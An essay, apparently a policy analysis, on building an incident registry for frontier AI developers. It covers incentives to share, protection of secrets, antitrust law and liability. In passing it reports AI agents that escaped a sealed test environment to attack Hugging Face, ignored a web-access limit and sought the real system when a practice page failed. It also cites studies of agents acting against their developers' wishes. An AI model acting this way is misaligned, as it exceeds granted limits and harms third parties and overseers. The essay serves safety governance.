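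A registry changes this calculation because it sends the same report to every member. If all five rivals gain 8, so does the average rival, and the report is again worth −0.5 to the developer that wrote it, just as it would be with only two members. Developers outside the registry would restore some of the effect that Snidal described. If four comparable companies stayed outside and gained nothing, the average rival would gain about 4.4, and the report would be worth about 2 to the developer that wrote it. But this advantage comes from withholding safety lessons from those four companies, which is bad for everyone who uses their models.

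Snidal's conclusion is also disputed within political science. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions, one of them about how states measure relative gains. The choice of measure matters when companies differ in size. If a developer worth 100 gains 3 and one worth 20 gains 2, the larger developer gains more in absolute terms but less in proportion to its size, 3% compared with 10%.

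There are probably too few leading developers for their number alone to stop them worrying that others will gain more from the registry. A developer that competes with one rival for the same customers will compare itself with that rival, however many others belong. Lieshout suggests that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to unequal gains. By that reasoning, a leading developer should be fairly relaxed about helping a start-up and most reluctant to help a company almost level with it.

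### Firms that share security information

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to share information about attacks on their computers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, assumed that a company working alone spends on security until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. They found that companies each spend less on security when they share information. Overall security can rise or fall, but each company can reach its previous level for less money. Without suitable incentives, however, each company tries to use the others' information while withholding its own, and they all invest too little.

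A small example shows why a company might be tempted to withhold information. Suppose two companies each need 10 units of protection, and information from the other company is worth half of what that company spends. If both share, each can spend about 6.7, because 6.7 plus half of 6.7 is about 10. If one withholds its information, the other has to spend the full 10. The company that withholds still receives the other's information, which is worth 5 units, so it needs to spend only 5.

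This result qualifies the earlier worry about moral hazard. If members of an incident registry spent less on their own monitoring, they would not necessarily be careless, since each might be avoiding work that another had already done. The danger is that a member might cut its spending because it expected warnings from competitors, who then decided not to send them.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, looked more closely at competition. They wrote about the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that the US government has encouraged companies to set up in many industries. In their model, companies with similar products compete on price, and each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share. They found that sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas Gordon and colleagues found lower spending. The results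 probably differ because better security also attracts customers in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

Two of their other results differ from expectations in international relations. They found that larger companies benefit more from sharing, whereas Keohane expected the keenest members to be those with little to give. The two claims are compatible if a large company has more sales to protect but also more information to give away. They also found that sharing is more valuable when customers can more easily replace one company's product with another's. A theory of relative gains would predict that close competitors are the least willing to share.

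The disagreement comes partly from the assumptions. The companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's model care about their own profit and do not mind if a rival earns more. Companies that sell nearly identical products also tend to have thin margins, so they have a lot to gain from anything that makes customers more willing to buy from all of them. If frontier developers have the same priorities, the similarity of their AI models is an argument for a registry.

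The comparison is weaker for control incidents than for cyberattacks. A company that reports an attack describes what a criminal did to it, and its competitors face the same criminals, whereas a developer that reports a control incident describes a fault in its own product or testing. If customers hear of the report and can easily switch to another model, close substitutes raise *c* as well as *b*. Results about sharing information on attackers therefore probably overstate how willing developers are to report their own failures.

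## Commercial secrets in incident reports

A developer that explains how its agent went wrong also reveals a good deal about the agent. Competitors can use this information even if they never face the same failure, so a report can hurt the developer even when no customer hears of the incident. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a scheme for sharing information soon loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage.

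### What a candid report gives away

Competitors may learn from an incident report what an unreleased model can do. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI revealed that it was testing models able to escape a sealed environment and attack a real company. Dates can be revealing too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of the most useful dates for that assessment was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Competitors normally see only the release date, so an incident report that named the model and gave that date could show them how far the developer's internal work was ahead of its products.

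A developer also has to describe a test to explain what went wrong in it. When Anthropic wrote that it had searched 141,006 runs, competitors learned something about the scale of its cybersecurity testing. Attributing a failure to training reveals more, because other developers can act on the explanation only if they know which part of the training to change. Similarly, to learn from a monitor that missed an incident, readers need to know what it looked at and why it raised no alarm, which an attacker would also like to know.

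Some of the secrets in an incident report belong to people other than the developer. An agent's logs contain whatever it was working on, which may include a customer's code or messages, or data from a system it has broken into. A report may also describe an unfixed weakness, such as a way to escape a type of test environment that several developers use.

### Commercial value and danger

A registry should keep a method for training better agents from other developers, because it is worth a lot to competitors and is mostly harmless in anyone else's hands. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards has little commercial value, but a criminal could use it the same day, so the registry should send it to other developers immediately and keep it from the public.

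| In the report | Value to a competitor | Danger if it spreads | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of an unreleased model | High until release | High for skills such as hacking | Delay; few readers for dangerous skills |
| Training and evaluation methods | High, perhaps for months | Usually low | Leave out or delay the details |
| Design of safeguards | Moderate | High, because attackers could work around them | Only members' security staff may read it |
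| Customers' data | Some | Harm to the people concerned | Delete before filing |
| Unrepaired weakness | Low | High until repaired | Tell those who can repair it at once, and others later |

Some information is both commercially valuable and dangerous to share. A technique that speeds up AI research gives its owner a lead, and if it spreads, every developer may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A company can cite that danger to protect its lead, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether safety or commercial advantage is the stronger motive.

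A registry would also put in one place material that a thief now has to steal from several companies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for securing AI. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first and the sharing of information and incidents second. A badly protected registry would improve sharing but undermine efforts to deter theft.

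### States have secrets too

Governments also withhold information from regimes they support. In the mid-1990s the United States helped set up and fund a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but it refused to share evidence linking senior leaders to atrocities. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials kept quiet, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act.

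The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), attribute these silences to what other actors would do with the information. A government that publishes an intercepted phone call will prompt the target to change phones, and publishing an informer's words may get the informer killed. The United States won support during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 by publishing photographs of the Soviet missiles, but the CIA complained in a 1963 memo that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

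Carnegie and Carson call such losses adaptation costs. A government that knows of a violation weighs these costs against the benefit of exposing the offender or clearing its own name. The same reasoning applies to company data that governments hold. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipbuilders' input costs, arguing that disclosure would put the companies at a competitive disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real commercial secrets or hiding a breach of the rules.

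Since Keohane, scholars have mostly valued international organisations for spreading information. Carnegie and Carson argue that organisations should treat sensitive information more like a bank vault would. A government gives its evidence to a few vetted officials, who store it securely, check whether it is sound and announce only their conclusions. Adaptation costs fall because few people see the details, while most of the benefit remains because other governments trust the officials' judgement. The government will share if the benefit exceeds the remaining cost, so the protection does not have to be perfect.

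The evidence for this argument comes from nuclear inspections, war crimes trials, and disputes over trade and foreign investment. Carnegie and Carson combine statistical analysis of new data with archives and interviews. Officials told them that organisations with narrow tasks and small staffs kept secrets well. One admitted that members expected a few countries known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems, but the systems still kept out nearly everyone else. These officials had reason to describe their own security as good, and they could not count leaks nobody had noticed. The archives are stronger evidence about motives, because officials wrote memos like the one from 1963 for one another, not for researchers.

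The argument applies only partly to developers. Governments in these cases mostly have evidence about someone else's violation, and they gain when the offender faces pressure or punishment. A developer reporting its own incident gains nothing similar, unless it wants to correct a rumour that is worse than the truth. Confidentiality can therefore reduce the harm a developer suffers from reporting, but the registry still has to give it a reason to report, such as access to other members' reports.

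### Trade secrets, staff and time

Companies have legal protection for their secrets that governments lack. A government can prosecute its own leakers, but it has no court in which to recover a secret from another state. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. A company that publishes a trade secret permanently loses this protection, but it can normally share the secret under binding confidentiality terms and stay protected. A registry would therefore need every reader to accept such terms.

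Trade secret law allows a competitor to work out a company's secret method independently or by studying a product on sale. A registry member might therefore prefer not to read a rival's detailed account of how it trained a model, because if the member's own engineers later found the same method, it might have to prove that they had not taken it from the registry.

Companies also lose secrets when employees change jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company are all headquartered in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who leave may not take documents or use their former employer's trade secrets, but they will remember which experiments failed. Competitors have probably already learned some of what a report would reveal this way, so filing it gives away less. But an engineer who has read six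 companies' reports can do more damage by leaving than one who knows only one company's work. The operator's staff could do similar damage, so they should probably have to wait before taking a job with any member.

A developer's lead may last only months, whereas an intelligence service may rely on the same informer or satellite for years. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the pace, a three-month-old secret is as dated as a six-month-old one used to be. Short-lived secrets are easier to share after a delay, but a lawsuit over a leak may well outlast the advantage it was meant to protect.

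### Limits on readers, uses and timing

A registry can divide each report into tiers, so that the operator sees everything, members' safety staff see the technical cause, and the public sees a short warning. Kolt and colleagues would share the details of how companies build their models only with governments, but they concede that these details overlap with information about safeguards. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its instructions is a safeguard that also improves the product.

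The proposed tiers separate information mainly by its commercial value. Evidence that a model can help with hacking or biological weapons would go to every contributing developer and to independent experts, who would be required to have highly effective information security. A registry that also sorted reports by danger would need a narrower tier for this material.

Access tiers reduce learning when the people who could use a detail are not allowed to see it. Carnegie and Carson describe a similar mismatch at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need votes from Ghana and Estonia. A developer might gladly show a full report to a company that sells something different, but the developer's closest competitor, which probably runs the most similar agents, would have more use for it.

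Limits on permitted use, like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, allow more people to read a report because readers may apply it only to safety. If members obey these limits, they do little to reduce what members learn, but nobody outside a company can easily check why its engineers changed a model. A member could let only its safety staff read the reports. That would have worked for Anthropic's July findings, which required closing a network connection, but not for the September findings, which pointed to how the models reasoned, because the people who could change that work on training.

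Delaying a report works well for secrets that lose their value quickly, but lessons go out of date too. Suppose the commercial value of a report's details halves every three months, and each of the five other members has a 2% chance per month of the same failure until it learns the lesson. The chance that at least one of them repeats the failure during a delay of *m* months is then 1 − 0.98<sup>5*m*</sup>.

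| Delay | Commercial value left | Chance that another member repeats the failure first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 3 months | 50% | 26% |
| 6 months | 25% | 45% |
| 12 months | 6% | 70% |

A registry can avoid much of this trade-off by sending a short warning immediately and the details later. OpenAI's preliminary announcement in July was enough for Anthropic to start its search. A warning without the details would help much less with a failure that other developers can prevent only by changing their training.

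### Nameless reports in a small group

De-identification, which removes the details that show who submitted a report, works badly when a registry has few members. With six members, an outsider has a one-in-six chance of guessing who submitted an anonymous report, and another member has a one-in-five chance because it can rule itself out. If only two members offer the kind of product described, an outsider's chance rises to one in two, and the one that didn't submit the report knows that the other did.

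| What the report reveals | Outsider's chance of guessing | Member without the product | Member with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the product | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| A product that three members offer | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| A product that two members offer | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | Certain |

De-identification thus hides least from the reporting developer's closest competitor. The table also assumes that every member is equally likely to have an incident. If one developer runs half of all the tests and has half of all the incidents, an outsider who guesses that developer every time will be right about half the time.

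Members would learn more if they could tell which reports came from the same company, because a repeated failure suggests that an earlier repair did not work. The operator could give each member a fixed code name, but readers could then combine details from its reports to identify it. Suppose the registry has six members and one of them files four reports. If each of the other five has an even chance of fitting the description in any one report, the chance that a particular company fits all four is 1 in 16. The chance that none of the five fits all four, which would leave only the company that filed them, is (15/16)<sup>5</sup>, or about 72%.

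Removing details harms some incident reports more than others. In the visa case, the operator could replace "Claude" with "a model" and "State Department" with "a public authority", and leave out the number of applications. Other developers would still learn what had triggered the incident and what to look for in their own tests. An incident caused by an unusual training method would be much harder to disguise, because readers could not understand the failure without knowing the method.

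Carnegie and Carson see two flaws in what intelligence officials call scrubbing, the removal of sensitive details before release. Scrubbing may remove the facts that made the information useful. It also gives readers less reason to believe the information, because the source usually has an interest in the outcome and readers can no longer check its claims. De-identification makes the second flaw worse, since readers don't know whose interest to allow for. The registry's operator knows who wrote the report, so it can partly make up for this by checking the claims itself.

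### Totals, and lessons without the report

An operator could hide individual incidents by publishing only totals, but this is also harder with few members. If the operator announces 14 incidents involving a product that only two members offer, a company that had five of them can work out that its competitor had nine. With three contributors, no company can do this alone, although two could by combining their figures. The operator should therefore not publish totals from fewer than three companies, which rules out totals for many of the newest products.

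Incident totals can show members that a kind of failure is becoming more common, and so where to look, but not why it happens. Carnegie and Carson observe that overall figures for the harm done are often not enough in trade disputes, and the decision can depend on one company's accounts or contracts. A member trying to repair an agent would similarly need details of individual incidents.

The registry's operator could read full reports and pass on only the lesson. For example, it could combine three companies' incidents into one test that any developer could run, without revealing which company contributed what. This is probably the best compromise for most control incidents, because members need to know what to check more than they need to know how a competitor discovered the problem.

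Members would then depend heavily on the operator's understanding of each incident. An operator that had turned Anthropic's July report into a lesson would have passed on the company's incomplete account of the cause. An expert at another company who had read the transcripts might have noticed what was missing. The operator should therefore keep the full reports, revise its lessons when the reporting company changes its account, and let a few outside specialists examine the evidence when the cause is in doubt.

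### The redactions in METR's assessment

For its November 2026 assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it metrics from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

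There is a reasonable case for the redactions. Anthropic might not have shown METR the data at all if it had been unable to control what was published. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment. Anthropic's chief executive had also called on the industry in September to slow down, so publishing material that helped competitors speed up would have been odd. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and disclose whether its findings depended on that material.

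Readers still could not check those conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

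Anthropic's August risk report shows how withholding material can change readers' impressions. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound more certain than it was.

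A company can also withhold evidence without any visible redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026, found no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. Anthropic's report still relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. A registry could require members to mark every omission and say whether the reason was commercial value, danger or someone's privacy. Readers would then know what kind of detail was missing, and the registry's operator could check whether the stated reason was true.

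The redactions have since led to a dispute over who may see the evidence in confidence. In late November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, giving the same reason as for the redactions. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked in a reply of the same title for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish the assessment is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

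Byrne is in effect proposing that Anthropic share the material with the committee in confidence. His argument is strong against Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it, because a parliamentary committee does not develop AI and could accelerate other developers only if the material leaked. Anthropic could reply that it has no evidence of how well the committee keeps such secrets. A new registry operator would face the same doubt, and might have to start with less sensitive reports until it had a record of keeping them confidential.

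Incident reports may need less secrecy than this case suggests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report. This risk is much more closely related to control incidents than the speed of Anthropic's research is. But METR does not compete with the companies it studies, and a developer might redact more from a report that its rivals would read.

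## Antitrust and liability law above the members

A court can order a developer to hand over a report that it filed in confidence, and can punish the developer for exchanging reports with competitors. Few courts can do either to a government, so this is the difference between firms and states that Keohane's theory covers least.

Keohane likened regimes to the quasi-agreements of oligopolists, but only governments may make such arrangements freely. In 1978 an American trade union sued the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its members for fixing the price of oil. A federal court dismissed the suit because the members were sovereign states. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1981 because it did not want American judges ruling on other governments' oil policies. Private companies that agreed on prices in the same way would have committed a crime.

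### When an exchange of information is unlawful

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the harm to competition outweighs the gains. An exchange of information normally falls under the rule of reason unless it helps carry out a per se offence.

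Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1920s show roughly what information competitors may lawfully exchange. In 1921 the Court ruled against several hundred hardwood producers who had sent one another detailed reports of their sales, prices and stocks while their association urged them not to produce too much. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to exchange average costs and past sales figures through an association that did not reveal which company had supplied which figure. In 1978 the Court added that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. A registry with six members would invite scrutiny because there are so few of them, but reports of recent incidents are very different from price lists.

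American antitrust law lets rivals watch one another and adjust their behavior, as Fellner's oligopolists did, as long as they do not agree to do so. Courts infer agreements partly from what rivals have told each other, so the communication that makes a regime useful to governments exposes companies to suspicion of collusion.

The European Union's rule, Article 101 of its main treaty, also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough to establish such a practice. European courts presume that a company takes a competitor's plans into account if it learns of them and stays in the market. They treat some exchanges, such as those about future prices, as restrictions "by object", so the authorities need not prove any effect on the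 market. A company can still defend an agreement by showing that it produces benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

Technical cooperation can also break antitrust law. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's filler neck. Members of a registry could break the law in a similar way if a discussion of a past failure turned into an understanding about how much testing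 was enough.

### Sorting what a registry would hold

Most of what members need to know about an incident has little to do with how they compete. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, who favour light regulation, would ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. That test works fairly well for separating the registry information that raises antitrust concerns from the rest.

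| Content | Antitrust risk | Reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a past incident | Low | Concerns the past, and each company decides alone what to do about it | Share with members |
| Attack indicators, such as an address that an intruder used | Low | Help each company defend itself | Share at once |
| Incident totals | Low, if readers cannot work out any one company's share | May reveal a competitor's activity | Operator compiles them |
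| Abilities of an unreleased model | Moderate to high | Reveal a future product | Operator only, or wait for release |
| Release dates and capability plans | High | Allow rivals to time their own releases or to relax | Leave out |
| Joint decision to delay a model | Highest | Restricts output by agreement | Each company decides alone |

a16z (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws a similar line in a comment to the US antitrust agencies. It wants explicit protection for sharing information about cybersecurity and the misuse of AI, but thinks that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should remain highly suspect. The firm invests in start-ups that compete with the largest developers, so it has an interest in keeping the second group of exchanges illegal. That it would nevertheless protect the first group suggests that sharing attack indicators is not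 very controversial.

The Frontier Model Forum designed the existing scheme among developers partly to ensure antitrust compliance, and the scheme mostly avoids antitrust risk. Vulnerabilities and threats belong in the first two rows of the table. The Forum's remaining category, dangerous capabilities, is harder to place, because a warning that a model can carry out cyberattacks may also reveal to competitors what a company is about to sell.

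A single entry can contain both kinds of information. A developer might write that its agent ignored a limit on web access, and that it will retrain the model before releasing it in March. Other members need to know that the agent ignored the limit. The operator should remove the date, and preferably the plan to release, before anyone else reads the entry.

In health-care guidance issued in 1996 and withdrawn in 2023, American antitrust agencies described exchanges of price and wage data that they considered safe. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. A registry with six developers would pass if each had the same number of incidents, about 17% of the total, but would fail if one had half of them. An account of a technical failure is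 less sensitive than a price, so a registry should not need to wait three months before warning its members.

Expelling silent members works well in the reporting game, but an expelled company may sue. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supplies retailer, the Supreme Court held that expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that retailers needed to compete. The more valuable a registry became, the more closely a court might examine its reasons for expelling a member. The rules should therefore state the grounds for expulsion in advance and give the accused company a hearing.

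### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly expressed broad agreement the same day. Six days later four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions less valuable.

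The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to collective restraint as a substitute for each company's own responsibility. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

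The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea may have accepted an offer, or may simply hold the same opinion. The court hearing the claims does not appear to have ruled on them by early December 2026.

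Even a weak antitrust suit worries a company, because plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Together they lose $10 million a month, so the award would be $30 million for each month of the slowdown. A court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum.

The suit is about the pace of development, which a registry of past incidents would not restrict. But plaintiffs in such cases often point to meetings where rivals had a chance to agree, and registry meetings would qualify. An operator can reduce the legal risk by circulating an agenda, keeping minutes, having a lawyer attend and ending any conversation about releases.

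### A narrow waiver and its critics

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem when he asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, safety discussions among developers. He thought this would require a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name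 Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

The two sides disagree about how much Amodei's proposal would cover. Even an antitrust waiver limited to conversations would cover the most important thing on which the companies compete if the purpose of those conversations is to decide how fast they should all develop AI. Protection for incident reports is a much smaller request, and developers would probably win it more easily by asking for it separately.

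Congress had already considered a similar measure. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Gold (2026) revealed in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* a few days after Amodei's essay. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses another proposed bill, which would protect legitimate collaboration on AI security risks.

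Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One is a 1984 law on joint research and standards, which has since been extended. If companies notify the government of a joint research venture, courts judge it under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the invented example, the award would fall from $30 million a month to $10 million. The law covers the exchange and analysis of research information, so a registry that produced common tests might qualify.

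### What the Chamber's experts answered

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether competing AI firms should get special legal protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons, or whether the law should treat such agreements as ordinary cooperation. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, because the law might otherwise erode gradually. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the right incentives.

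One respondent warned the agencies against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a 1978 case in which a professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and only Congress can decide otherwise. An agreement among developers to delay a model because racing is dangerous would face the same objection, but an exchange of incident reports would not, since each member remains free to release whatever it likes.

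The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not say how many experts gave each one, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was. The answers also concern slowdowns rather than incident reports. Experts who reject an exemption for slowdowns might see no need for one for incident reports, or might be more willing to grant it.

Guidance on cooperation among competitors has been missing since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew guidelines dating from 2000. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress, and in November the experts were still asking for guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comments for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.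 A more modest proposal, published on the legal affairs site Lawfare, would have the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Whether the leading developers may use a safe harbour could depend on its details. a16z suggests thresholds based on market share and on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Six equal companies would score about 1,667, just under the 1,800 above which the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. If their shares were 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5%, they would score 2,150, and a safe harbour limited to less concentrated markets would exclude the companies with the most to report.

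Guidance is also limited because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop anyone else from suing, as the September suit shows. In 2000, for example, the Department of Justice told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information, excluding prices and buying decisions. A similar letter would give a registry some comfort and would probably influence a judge, but only a statute can stop ChatGPT subscribers from bringing a case.

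### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Under the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can already exchange indicators of cyber threats, defensive measures, and help in preventing and investigating attacks without breaking antitrust law, so long as they do it for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, customer lists or information about future competitive plans. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself, but not from lawsuits over a break-in.

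Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers even from plainly beneficial collaboration. The 2015 Act is an obvious model for a remedy and would already cover part of a registry. OpenAI could probably rely on it to tell rivals how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because that was an unauthorised attack on a computer system. Reports about the false police tip and the visa applications would probably fall outside it, because those incidents involved no break-in and were closer to pure control incidents.

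The future of the cyber information-sharing law is uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the latest extension would run to 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business groups, including the Chamber, asked for another ten years. They argued that advanced AI can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders depend on sharing information quickly.

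The House of Representatives put a ten-year renewal of the Act into its version of the defence bill, but the Senate did not. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech, an issue unrelated to antitrust. If the Act lapses again, companies' past exchanges under it will stay protected, but new ones will not. A registry that relied on the Act would therefore need terms that its members could also defend under ordinary antitrust law.

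### Why companies avoid recording harm

Antitrust law limits what members may exchange. Liability law can deter a company from writing a report at all, because the report would record what the company knew and when.

Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to build their own incident records and share them with his. After eight years, this has largely not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes much of the companies' silence to the law. Incident records document harms, and anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents through discovery, so a candid safety record may end up with a plaintiff's lawyer.

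McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 other suits had been waiting for the result. Courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective. Companies respond by collecting what he calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

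His evidence is long experience and many conversations, which cannot show how much of the silence comes from lawyers and how much from embarrassment or lack of interest. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published candid accounts of incidents, which seems to count against him, but few of those incidents injured anyone likely to sue for a large sum. An incident in which an agent caused a death would test his argument better, and a registry would need that report more than any other.

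Reading reports also creates legal risk. In a negligence case, much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the registry warns its members in March that agents may go looking for the real system when a practice page fails. In June, another member's agent does so and causes damage. The victim's lawyer can ask for that member's access log and show that the company had opened the warning. Hoefer expects incident records to help courts tell foreseeable failures from novel ones, and this would apply to every company that had read them.

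A registry's recommendations could also raise the standard of care. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs had them at the time. A judge could reason similarly about an inexpensive test that the registry's operator had recommended and a member had not run. This would benefit the public by giving members a reason to act on warnings, but a cautious company lawyer might see it as a reason not to join.

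### Privilege, limits on evidence and safe harbours

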